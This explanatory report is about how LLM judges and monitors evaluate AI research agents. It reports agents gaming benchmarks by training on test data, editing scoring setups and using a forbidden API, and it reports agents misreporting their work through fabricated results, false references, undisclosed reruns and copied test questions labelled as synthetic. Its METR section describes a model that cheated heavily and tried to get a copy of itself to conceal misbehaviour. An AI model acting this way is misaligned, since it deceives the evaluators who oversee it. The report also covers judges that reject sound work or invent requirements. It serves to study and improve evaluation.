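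However, a judge's reasons can be accurate without justifying its conclusion. In one of the papers that Lee and colleagues graded, an agent had proposed a new way to describe the surroundings of an atom. The judge was highly confident that the paper engaged properly with earlier work, and listed the methods it had compared. The scientist agreed that the paper made these comparisons, but objected that they only summarised earlier work and didn't explain why the new method took the form it did. A person who only checked the judge's reasons against the text would have found them all true and could have missed this problem.

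An LLM judge can also give different verdicts on identical input, because language models choose their words partly at random. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) compares two runs of the same GPT-5.5 judge on 941 decisions. The runs disagreed on 3.3% of them, about as often as either run disagreed with a human grader. Some of the disagreement between judge and human may therefore be random variation, which repeated grading can reduce.

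### Testing the PaperBench judge

Starace and colleagues built a separate test, JudgeEval, to find out how far they could trust their judge. Human experts graded five partial replications against the full rubrics, and the judge graded the same leaf criteria. OpenAI's o3-mini, the model they chose for the benchmark, achieved an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. A larger model, o1, scored only slightly higher, at 0.84.

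The overall score doesn't show how much the judge's performance varies by type of leaf. The o3-mini judge scored 0.94 on matching results, 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code. This makes sense, since comparing a number in a log with one in a paper is much easier than deciding from source code whether an algorithm is correct.

Five replications are a small sample, even though they contain many leaves. The test's builders wrote some of the replications from scratch and made others by modifying the original authors' code, so the sample may not contain the errors that agents typically make. Starace and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than an expert, and they left testing on deliberately deceptive submissions to future work.

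Later judges have done better on some similar tests, but a high score on one kind of submission doesn't guarantee a high score on another. *Idea2Plan* (2025) used the same approach for written research plans, and GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.937, although every model tested was too lenient. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the best judge of coding transcripts came within about one point of the human annotators. But *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers replications in the social sciences, found that judges' scores correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for the newer GPT-5. The two models' scores correlated at only 0.40 with each other, so the choice of judge could noticeably change an agent's result.

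### Judges that open files and run code

An evaluator can also let the judge find its own evidence. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the ordinary arrangement as

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the work under judgement, C is the material supplied with it and ŷ is the verdict. The judge has to decide from x and C alone. An agentic judge works in a loop instead. At each step t it chooses an action aₜ based on what it knows so far, sₜ, and receives a result oₜ. It adds the result to what it knows and continues until it is ready to decide:

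sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), and finally ŷ = g(s_T)

Here u is the rule for updating the judge's information, g is the rule for reaching a verdict and T is the step at which the judge stops. An action might be opening a log, searching the code for a dataset's name or rerunning an evaluation. If the paper reports an accuracy of 71%, the judge can search the logs for that number, find the run that produced it and check that run's configuration to see whether it used the stated method.

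Lee and colleagues used this kind of judge, with GPT-6 Astra running inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Nobody has to select files for the judge in advance, but it can still open the wrong ones or stop too early. It also can't recover logs that the research agent never saved.

You et al. compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mostly tested which answers people prefer, and judging that rarely requires opening files, so the result may understate the advantage for research. The case for agentic judges in research is still largely that some evidence can't be obtained any other way.

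### Panels of judges

Several judges can grade the same submission and vote. If three judges each make a mistake on 10% of items, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. With five judges it falls to 0.9%. The first extra judges help most, and Peng and colleagues likewise found that majority voting improved accuracy with diminishing returns.

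Judges' mistakes are rarely independent. If the renderer has dropped a command, every judge on the panel lacks the same evidence, so a unanimous verdict does little to show that the grade is right. Using several copies of one model also preserves that model's consistent errors.

Other panels divide the work: one judge checks the code and another the statistics, or one raises objections that another must answer. You and colleagues note that giving judges different titles changes little if they all do the same scoring. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* found that adding an auditor based on a larger model reduced unsupported verdicts by 6 percentage points in the fact-checking experiment with the evidence withheld. But the larger model gave the fewest unsupported verdicts when it judged alone, so at least in this case the extra roles weren't necessary.

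A panel can also look better than it is because of how evaluators test it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that when human raters disagree, merging their ratings into a single label often makes LLM judges appear to match or surpass people. A panel that agrees well with the merged label may only be reproducing a compromise that hides real disagreement among the raters.

### Combining verdicts into a score

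PaperBench passes scores up the tree as weighted averages. A leaf scores 1 or 0, and every other node v scores

S(v) = Σ w_c S(c) / Σ w_c

where the sums run over the node's children c, and w_c is the weight that the rubric's writers gave to each child.

Suppose a rubric has three leaves. The first two, "the code implements the method" (weight 3) and "the experiment ran" (weight 1), belong to a branch with weight 2. The third, "the results match the paper", has weight 1 and hangs directly from the root. If the code is correct but the experiment never ran, the branch scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75. The whole submission scores (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 0.50.

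The agent gets half the marks without producing a result. PaperBench is designed to measure partial progress, so a score of 50% does not mean that half the findings were replicated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main PaperBench experiment, scored 21.0% overall. It scored 35.4% on code leaves, 1.8% on execution leaves and 0.7% on result leaves.

The weights also determine how much a judge's mistake changes the score. In the example, wrongly failing the code leaf would lower the score by 50 points, while wrongly passing the execution leaf would raise it by about 17.

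### A monitor, a judge and a clean run

Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EXP-Bench*, were less willing to let success in one part compensate for failure in another. They gave agents 461 tasks based on 51 published AI papers, each with a research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code. Grading took place in sequence:

1. A monitor based on a language model searched the agent's logs for forbidden behaviour. This included opening the original paper, switching to other versions of the code and using invented data.
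2. An LLM judge compared the experimental design, the implementation and the conclusion with the known solution.
3. A program ran the agent's code in a clean environment to see whether it worked and produced the expected outputs.

Runs that failed the first check never reached the third. This saved time, but if the monitor flagged a run by mistake, the failure stood. Because running code is slow, Kon and colleagues executed only some of the remaining submissions.

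Among the executed submissions, the average score was 20.6% when only the monitor's check counted. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, to 0.4% when the implementation did too, and to 0.2% when the code also had to run.

Each measure on its own can give credit for worthless work. An agent can guess the right conclusion without doing a valid experiment, and code that does the wrong thing can still run without an error. Requiring the parts to succeed together prevents much of this, but it also denies credit for partial work that deserves it, so Kon and colleagues report the separate scores too.

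### From single items to whole papers

Lee and colleagues graded follow-up research that had no correct answer. Scientists described what a successful paper would have to contain, and an AI agent turned this into a task description and rubrics. The scientists then made 112 edits. The agents doing the research received all the conditions in advance, unlike those in PaperBench.

Each submission had to meet three conditions. Integrity meant that the work was free of fabricated or unverifiable claims, completeness that it included everything required, and sufficiency that it met the scientist's standard for success. If a condition has N items, the share passed is

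p = (number of items passed) / N

Under strict grading, a submission meets the condition only if p = 1. Under what Lee and colleagues call "almost" grading, p ≥ 0.9 is enough.

The table shows five of the nine agents. The first two columns give the share of individual items passed, and the other columns give the share of 15 papers that met each condition under strict grading.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Other items passed | Papers with integrity | Complete papers | Sufficient papers |
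|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.77% | 83.62% | 73.33% | 6.67% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.38% | 80.00% | 26.67% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.73% | 74.89% | 40.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.50% | 71.00% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.41% | 44.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the nine agents produced a paper that met all three conditions. GPT-6 Astra passed more than 80% of the items on completeness and sufficiency, but only one of its papers was complete and none was sufficient.

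Much of this gap is arithmetic. If a rubric has 20 items and an agent passes each independently with probability q, it passes all of them with probability q²⁰. For q = 0.9777 this is 64%, and for q = 0.8362 it is 3%. Real items aren't independent, and the way failures cluster can change the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 passed more integrity items than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had six papers with no integrity failure and Opus had four, because Sol's failures were concentrated in fewer papers.

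"Almost" grading, which uses a 90% threshold, shows how close some papers came to passing strict grading. With this threshold, 53.33% of GPT-6 Astra's papers were complete and 26.67% were sufficient. Strict grading is easier to defend for integrity than for completeness. A missing log file may be easy to supply afterwards, but a paper with one invented result shouldn't pass even if its other results are genuine.

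Strict grading also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of the items that a submission satisfies. A perfect submission with 20 equally weighted items would lose about two points on average under PaperBench's method, but would have a 33% chance of failing under strict grading. To reduce this risk, Lee and colleagues ran the judge four times and passed an item only if at least three runs agreed. In the example, this lowers the chance of failing to about 5% if the mistakes are independent. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, the chance stays at 33%.

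Lee and colleagues also graded 52 submissions four times with each of two judges. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same rating all four times on 92.7% of integrity items, compared with 87.6% for GPT-6 Astra. But Opus's verdicts on whether a whole submission passed the integrity check were consistent for only 69.2% of submissions, compared with 86.5% for Astra. This is probably because Astra's rating changes were more often in submissions that had already failed on other items, so they didn't affect the overall verdict.

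## Why judges miss breaches of the task's rules

A scope violation can look like ordinary work. One of the benchmarks that Rank and colleagues used tests whether a model can call software functions correctly. Its test questions are stored online in a subset named "train". The agent GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this and trained on them, and over 12 runs it did so with three of the four base models. The script looks normal because a training script is supposed to load training data. To recognise the breach, a judge has to know the rule against training on test data, find the line that loads the file, and know what the file contains.

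A breach of the task's rules may not show in the write-up or in any single file, so a judge may have to compare the rules with everything the agent did to find it. A judge can miss a breach because it lacks some of the rules or part of the record, or because it has both and doesn't connect them.

### Rules that state an intention

Evaluators can't list every forbidden act in advance, so they state a rule's purpose and add the breaches they have thought of or already seen. In early trials of PostTrainBench, one agent edited the scoring software to raise its score, and another downloaded an instruction-tuned model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues responded by revising the agents' instructions and adding an LLM judge. The final rules explicitly forbid both acts. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, suggests that four of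 the seven rules may be patches for breaches already seen. Such a list covers past breaches well, but the judge has to infer what else the rules were meant to exclude.

The hardest cases to judge are those where an agent learns from the test without copying it. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the numbers of the function-calling questions its model had failed and generated training data aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the scoring files of a medical benchmark, extracted the themes and grading criteria, and wrote training examples to match. Rank and colleagues count both as contamination. But their rule bans training on test questions and answers, and their instructions to the judge allow an agent to view the questions and train on similar data that doesn't overlap with the test, so a judge that applied the wording literally could clear both agents.

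The instructions are also unclear about how much proof the judge needs. A case counts as forbidden if the judge can't determine whether there is an overlap, but the judge is also told to report no contamination if the arguments against it outweigh the arguments for it. When the evidence leans against contamination without settling the question, the judge is therefore told both to flag the case and to pass it.

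A judge may also receive different rules from the agent. The PostTrainBench judge, GPT-5.1 Codex, had to check only two of the prohibitions, and one of them in a weaker form than the agent had received. (The API in the last row is the service through which programs send requests to OpenAI's models.)

| Rule for the agent | What the judge had to check | What agents did |
|---|---|---|
| No training on test questions or answers | Whether the code used test data for training | 23 flagged cases |
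| No downloading of an instruction-tuned version, and no fine-tuning of any other model | Whether the agent trained, submitted or examined the internals of another model (downloading one to view or test it was acceptable) | Kimi K2.5 submitted an instruction-tuned model |
| No changes to the scoring script or its text templates | Nothing | Gemini 3 Pro relabelled its model so that the script applied a different template |
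| No use of the OpenAI API except for scoring | Nothing | GPT-5.1 Codex Max used it to generate training data |

A judge that answered both of its questions correctly would still have missed the last two breaches. Adding questions about them would have helped only partly. Gemini 3 Pro edited its own model's configuration, not the protected files, so the judge would have had to decide whether the rule was meant to cover that. The API rule was in the scoring script, so a judge given only the main list of rules wouldn't have known about it.

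### Evidence spread over a long log

In the API breach, the relevant parts of the record were also hours apart. About two and a half hours into its run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate data with the API and turned to public datasets instead. Several training attempts then produced garbled output. Around the seventh hour, the agent considered using the API to create a few hundred writing examples and ran a script that called it. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the agent's context window by then.

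A long log can mislead a judge in the same way. Early on, the agent recognises a restriction and obeys it. Later, it runs short of training data and finds a way to produce some that seems sensible on its own. The judge has to connect the two parts to notice the breach.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges handle different kinds of checks. Do and colleagues gave coding agents small jobs in existing software projects, such as completing a function or moving it to another file, and looked for 11 types of unwanted behaviour. LLM judges assessed four of these types from the agents' logs. To test the judges, the researchers drew 200 runs at random, had three annotators label each one, and treated the majority label as correct. The table shows how often each judge agreed with that label, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

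| Check | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the required files and no others? | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it follow the instructions? | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Did it leave the software environment intact? | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it avoid wasting computing resources? | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

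To check whether the agent opened certain files, the judge receives a list of the files and searches the log for commands that open them. Its prompt describes which commands count. To check instruction following, the judge has to follow all of the agent's actions and decide whether their combined outcome meets every requirement. Do and colleagues think this difference is why the judges did worse on instruction following. A scope check is more like the instruction-following check, because a forbidden act could be anywhere in the log and may be forbidden only because of what came before it.

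Different instructions may also explain some of the gap. The annotators received the task and the log. The judges also received a list of requirements and were told to be strict and to fail the agent if it missed any of them. Annotators could easily pass an agent that did the job but neglected a minor requirement, while a judge would fail it.

Agreement is much weaker by kappa than by percentage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the annotators on instruction following in 68.5% of runs, but its kappa was −0.12, so chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. Only Gemini's check of file reads shows strong agreement on both measures.

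Do and colleagues attribute most of the negative values to rare violations, since a few disagreements can then push kappa below zero. This is correct, but it also means that the high percentages say little about whether a judge catches violations. For Gemini's check of the environment, 92.5% agreement leaves 15 disagreements in 200 runs. Suppose that the annotators flagged h runs, the judge flagged j, and both flagged a of the same ones. Then

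h + j = 15 + 2a

and kappa is negative only if a is smaller than hj/200, the overlap expected by chance. If a were 1, then h + j would be 17, hj could be at most 72, and the chance overlap would be at most 0.36. Kappa would then be positive. The same holds for any larger overlap, unless violations were the norm. So if both figures describe the same 200 runs, a must be zero: the judge did not catch a single violation that the annotators had found.

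The same reasoning applies to Gemini's check of resources and to Claude's two checks with 98% agreement. There may have been only one or two violations to find, too few to estimate how often these judges would miss one. A judge that approved every run would have agreed with the annotators about as often.

### Earlier decisions the judge was not shown

Requests in a real project are often short because the researcher and the agent have already settled the details. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) took 75 requests from researchers' sessions with AI agents and restored each project folder to its state at the time of the request. The folders held 41 files on average, including outdated versions and failed attempts. Seven models had to carry out the requests. Each also received a summary of the earlier requests that still applied, about ten per task.

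A GLM-5.3 judge graded the work against a hidden checklist of about 16 yes-or-no items per task, and a run succeeded only if it passed all of them. Some items came from the current request or from general professional standards. Others came from earlier decisions or from material in the folder, such as a paper whose method the code had to follow. Lin and colleagues calculated the success rate with and without this second group, using the same work and item verdicts. Each of the three models below had 225 runs.

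| Model | Success on the current request and general standards | Success with history and workspace added | Runs that passed the first test and failed the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% | 66 of 156 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% | 85 of 156 |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% | 93 of 157 |

If an evaluator had used only the shorter checklist, 42% to 59% of the runs it approved would have broken a requirement from the project's history or workspace. It would also have rated the three models as equally good, although DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost 12 points higher than Kimi-K3 on the longer list.

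The success rate fell partly because a run must pass every item on the list, so adding items can only lower it. The comparison varied the checklist but not the material the judge read, so it doesn't directly measure a judge's recall. But a judge that has no record of an earlier decision can't check whether the agent respected it, so it is in much the same position as a judge with the shorter list.

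One task shows what such a judge would overlook. A researcher was reproducing a method for matching photographs to a three-dimensional scene, and training had stalled because one part of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, stayed at zero. The researcher asked the agent to repair the training and keep the method consistent with a paper in the folder. Two separate attempts got training to run again with a nonzero loss, but one passed all 20 items and the other passed 16. The agent in the weaker attempt had replaced a distance with its square without adjusting the related settings, merged two separate tests of overlap into one, and used coordinates that pushed some samples to the edge of the grid. The log shows a successful repair, and only a comparison with the paper reveals these changes.

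These results depend on LLM verdicts too. Lin and colleagues compared two other judges on 9,874 verdicts and found 92.8% agreement, with a kappa of 0.72. In 648 of the 715 disagreements, the DeepSeek judge failed an item that the Qwen judge passed, so the choice of judge affects how strict the benchmark is. Task authors reviewed failed items while building the benchmark, but Lin and colleagues say independent human labels are still needed to establish how reliable the judges are.

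### Write-ups that omit the breach

A judge that reads only the write-up depends on what the agent chose to disclose, and in Epoch's study GPT-5.6 Sol did not disclose its reruns. A judge that also reads the code may find more. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled part of one data script as an exact copy of two numbered test questions, and Kimi K2.5 explained in a script that it was submitting the instruction-tuned model because its own training had failed. Comments like these make breaches easy to spot, but an agent can leave them out or write misleading ones. In other scripts that Rank and colleagues audited, agents placed test questions among examples they described as synthetic.

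An agent can also fail to report a breach because it doesn't know about it. Opus 4.6 trained on a public collection of programming exercises that includes problems derived from HumanEval, the coding benchmark it was trying to improve on. Even an honest write-up that named the collection would not reveal the overlap. To find it, a judge would have to search the data for the test problems or already know they were there.

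Names can similarly mislead a judge. In another attempt at the photograph-matching repair, an agent kept the name of a component from the paper but replaced its calculation, which combines information from neighbouring points, with simpler operations on each point separately. If a write-up named the component, the agent would appear to have followed the paper.

Examining the checkpoint is more useful for detecting a substituted model than for detecting contamination. A grader can expose a substitution by comparing the checkpoint's weights with those of public models. But the weights contain no readable list of the training data, so a grader looking for contamination has to rely mainly on the code and the datasets.

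An agent that labels its copied questions is easier to catch than one that doesn't, which makes it harder to compare agents by how often a judge flags them. The PostTrainBench judge flagged 12 of the 84 runs by Opus 4.6 and none by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight of the flagged runs were on HumanEval, where Opus had only 12 runs. The difference between the two agents may well be real, but some of it could come from how openly each one labels what it copies. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may have missed some breaches and flagged some runs wrongly.

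### Judges that reject work within the rules

An evaluator worried about missed breaches may tell the judge to look harder and explain its findings. Jin and Chen (2026) show in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that this can produce many false accusations. They gave five models short programming problems, each with one correct and one faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the written requirement. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for an explanation and, if the model rejected the code, a corrected program. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected (the false-alarm rate) on HumanEval.

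| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Every model had a higher false-alarm rate with the fullest prompt than with the simplest one, although adding only a request for an explanation helped two of them slightly. For GPT-4o, the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from four to zero, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120, out of 164.

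Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48% of them, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example to demonstrate it. In another 14%, the model invented a requirement. A judge checking for breaches of the task's rules could also invent a rule, for instance by failing an agent for using a public dataset when the rules allow any data except the test questions.

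Most of these models are now old, and newer judges may make fewer such mistakes. A short function is also much simpler than a research submission. Still, an evaluator who lengthens a judge's prompt should test it on sound submissions as well as defective ones, because the longer prompt may catch more breaches only by making the judge reject more of everything.

Running the code removed many false alarms. When a model rejected a program and proposed a correction, Jin and Chen ran both versions on a set of tests. If the original passed and the correction behaved identically or broke something, they overturned the rejection. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on HumanEval fell from 70.7% to 23.2%, while the share of faulty programs it accepted rose from zero to 1.8%. Tests can't settle what a research rule was meant to forbid, but an evaluator can require the judge to quote the rule and the command that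 broke it. Jin and Chen similarly recommend asking for the exact requirement and a concrete counterexample.

Evaluators can also let people contest a verdict. Terminal-Bench ranks agents on command-line tasks, and its *leaderboard integrity update* describes a plan to run an agentic judge over every passing run submitted to the leaderboard and let submitters challenge the judge's findings. Checking only passing runs saves effort, since a breach in a failed run doesn't raise the score. Appeals can correct false alarms but do little about missed breaches, because a submitter has no reason to contest an undeserved pass.

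### How detection changed the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a model's score can depend on finding the breaches. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a person, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

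METR had to find the runs in which the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. The final answer doesn't always show that this happened, and a grader who examined only Sol's last submission could have missed the exploits it had put in earlier ones. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning as well as its outputs.

The estimate then depended on what METR did with the runs it had identified.

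| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. To see how this can happen, suppose that in ten runs on long tasks, the model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards the four cheating runs. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so these tasks are longer than the model's time horizon under the first treatment, shorter under the second, and equal to it under the third.

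Detection errors have a similar effect. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure but misses two of the four cases, the measured success rate rises from 30% to 50%. If it finds all four but wrongly flags one legitimate success as cheating, the rate falls to 20%. So even the standard method is reliable only if the evaluator identifies the cheating runs correctly.

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. The 270-hour figure is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Transformer notes that on the standard count, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR judged that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based that conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term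 trend in AI capabilities, rather than on any of the three estimates.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was overt enough for OpenAI and METR to detect. It would be more worried if a future model showed far less misconduct, because the model might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says a standard evaluation before release can't show whether a model has become more honest or only better at hiding misconduct, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

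## Why judges miss flaws in research method

A paper with a methodological flaw can still read well, because the agent that wrote it chooses which experiments to describe and can write as fluently about a bad experiment as a good one. Judges can find many flaws only by comparing the text with the code and logs.

| Flaw | What a reader of the paper sees | Where the flaw shows |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage (test data gets into training) | A high score | The code that loads and splits the data |
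| Selective reporting | One successful experiment | The log of every experiment |
| A weak baseline | A clear improvement | The baseline's settings and earlier published results |
| An invented result | A plausible number | The results file, or the lack of any run |

*ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit that makes several of these comparisons. The audit compares the score reported in the paper with the evaluator's output, allowing for noise, and looks up every reference in online databases. Language models search the code for violations of the task's specification and compare the code with the paper's method section. All four checks look for broken rules or false statements, so a paper that honestly reports an inadequate experiment would pass.

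### Choices that the final paper leaves out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four pitfalls: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data, misusing metrics, and selecting experiments by their test results (post-hoc selection bias). The researchers invented a task that neither system could have seen in training, in which a program had to learn a hidden rule that accepted or rejected sequences of coloured shapes.

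To test for leakage, the researchers gave a share p of the test examples the wrong label. A program that has perfectly learned the rule disagrees with every wrong label, so its measured accuracy is 1 − p. With 20% wrong labels, a score well above 80% means something has gone wrong.

Neither system trained on the test data. However, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another, when the ceiling was 70% or 80%. It had used a smaller sample of the supplied data or made up a new dataset, and the final papers did not always mention this. When a paper left it out, someone who read only the paper would see an excellent result and could not tell that the test had changed.

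To test for selective reporting, Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments from the systems' logs, ranked from best to worst, and made a second version of each set with the order of the test scores reversed. The training and validation scores, which a researcher may properly use to choose between methods, stayed the same. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same experiments in both versions. But after the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores in 49% of 200 trials, compared with none before. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test score favours lucky results, much like keeping the best of repeated runs, and the paper then reports only the chosen experiment.

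Some of the systems' choices were arbitrary. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four benchmarks from a list of 20, it took the first four 82.4% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 drew 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five levels when it could see the best existing scores, and 18.0% when it couldn't. Either system could give a sensible reason for its choice in a paper.

### Detection with and without the logs

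Luo and colleagues then measured how well an LLM judge could detect the four pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. When a pitfall was rare or absent, they added it by hand, for example by changing the code so that the training set included the test set. They gave the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rules for detecting that pitfall and either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

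| Pitfall | Recall, paper only | False-alarm rate, paper only | Recall, with logs and code | False-alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the judge flagged sound projects nearly as often as flawed ones, so a flag was little evidence of a flaw. Overall accuracy was 51.4%, and it rose to 74.0% with the logs and code. The improvement was greatest for leakage, which is visible in the code. The false-alarm rate remained highest for the choice of benchmark, probably because whether a benchmark suits a research question is partly a matter of opinion.

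If only 10% of projects had a pitfall, the precision of the judge with logs and code would be just 22%.

The test was easier than ordinary grading in that the instructions told the judge which pitfall to look for. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and a newer one would probably make better use of the logs. It would have less room to improve when given only the paper, because a judge can't recover a fact that the agent left out. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from what appears to be a later version of the study, in which accuracy was 81.5% with the artifacts and only 53.7% without them.

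### ResearchArena

Luo and colleagues planted some of the flaws they studied, whereas *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* examines flaws that agents produced on their own. For that paper, four researchers at Cornell built a simple framework called ResearchArena and tested three agents in it: Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running K2.5. Given short guidelines and a broad topic in computer science, such as compiler optimisation or computer vision, each agent had to find a research idea, carry out the experiments and write the paper. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 topics, for a total of 117 papers.

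The researchers assessed every paper in three ways:

- The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer, read only the paper and scored it from 0 to 10 on the scale used by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.
- All three agents reviewed the paper with read-only access to the code, logs and results. They also looked up its references online.
- Two of the researchers inspected the paper and its artifacts together, with the automated reviews in front of them.

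The first two rows of the table are average scores. The others give the share of each agent's 39 papers in which the human inspectors found a problem.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with artifacts | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper disagrees with its results or code | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
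| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Claude Code's average from the paper-only reviewer looks impressive. The same reviewer gave an average of 5.59 to 100 accepted ICLR papers and 5.34 to 100 rejected ones, so Claude Code seemed to be about as good as a typical human submission. But these averages are only 0.25 points apart, while human reviewers' scores for the same two groups differed by 1.52 points. The standard deviations were 0.59 for accepted papers and 0.75 for rejected ones. If the scores are roughly normal, the chance that a random accepted paper outscores a random rejected one is

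Φ(0.25 / √(0.59² + 0.75²)) = Φ(0.26) ≈ 60%

where guessing would give 50%. A score close to the human average is therefore weak evidence that a paper is as good as an average human one. The automated reviewer's written comments were less favourable to the agents. When the researchers read them and decided whether each amounted to an acceptance, they counted 52% of the rejected human papers as accepted, but only 41% of Claude Code's.

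Scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points when reviewers could see the artifacts. This drop doesn't isolate the effect of the artifacts, because the reviewers also changed, and they differed greatly in severity. Across all 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.9 and Kimi Code gave 5.7. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, all three agents would have scored higher with artifacts than without. The human papers also didn't go through the artifact review, and their scores might have fallen too.

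Comparing topics gives better evidence, since the same reviewers graded all of them. Eight topics required a graphics processor and five did not. The paper-only reviewer scored Kimi Code's papers 0.2 points higher on the graphics-processor topics, while reviewers with artifacts scored them 0.5 points lower. Codex's papers scored 0.6 points higher on these topics with the paper-only reviewer and slightly lower with the reviewers who had artifacts. The Cornell researchers think agents can write more polished papers in these well-established fields, but the experiments are harder to run correctly. The most extreme case was a Kimi Code paper on privacy in compressed models. The paper-only reviewer gave it 5.3, about the same as an average rejected human paper, and all three reviewers who saw the artifacts gave it zero.

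### The three failure modes

The Cornell researchers found three main failures in the experiments, the most serious of which was fabrication. The code for a Kimi Code paper on adapting image models generated each "result" by adding random variation to made-up benchmark figures. The paper also described analyses that had no code or logs. Claude Code fabricated less often, usually after its experiments had gone badly. One of its papers on compilers claimed an evaluation on 87 benchmark programs, but the artifacts supported only 20.

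In the second failure, the agent did not carry out its plan. It might plan a baseline or an ablation and never run it. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, and departed from its plans most often. Readers may not be able to detect this failure from the paper alone, because they don't know what the agent planned.

The third was the underpowered experiment, which was too small to support a general conclusion, typically because it used a single small dataset or a single random seed. Codex rarely fabricated anything, but 41% of its papers had this problem, and it described many of them as pilot studies. An evaluator who checked only whether the papers were truthful would have rated Codex very highly.

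The researchers judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference. The inspectors had read the automated reviews, so their findings are not an independent check on those reviews. Their findings of mismatched numbers are still fairly reliable, because anyone can compare a number in a paper with the results file.

### Fabricated papers that LLM reviewers accepted

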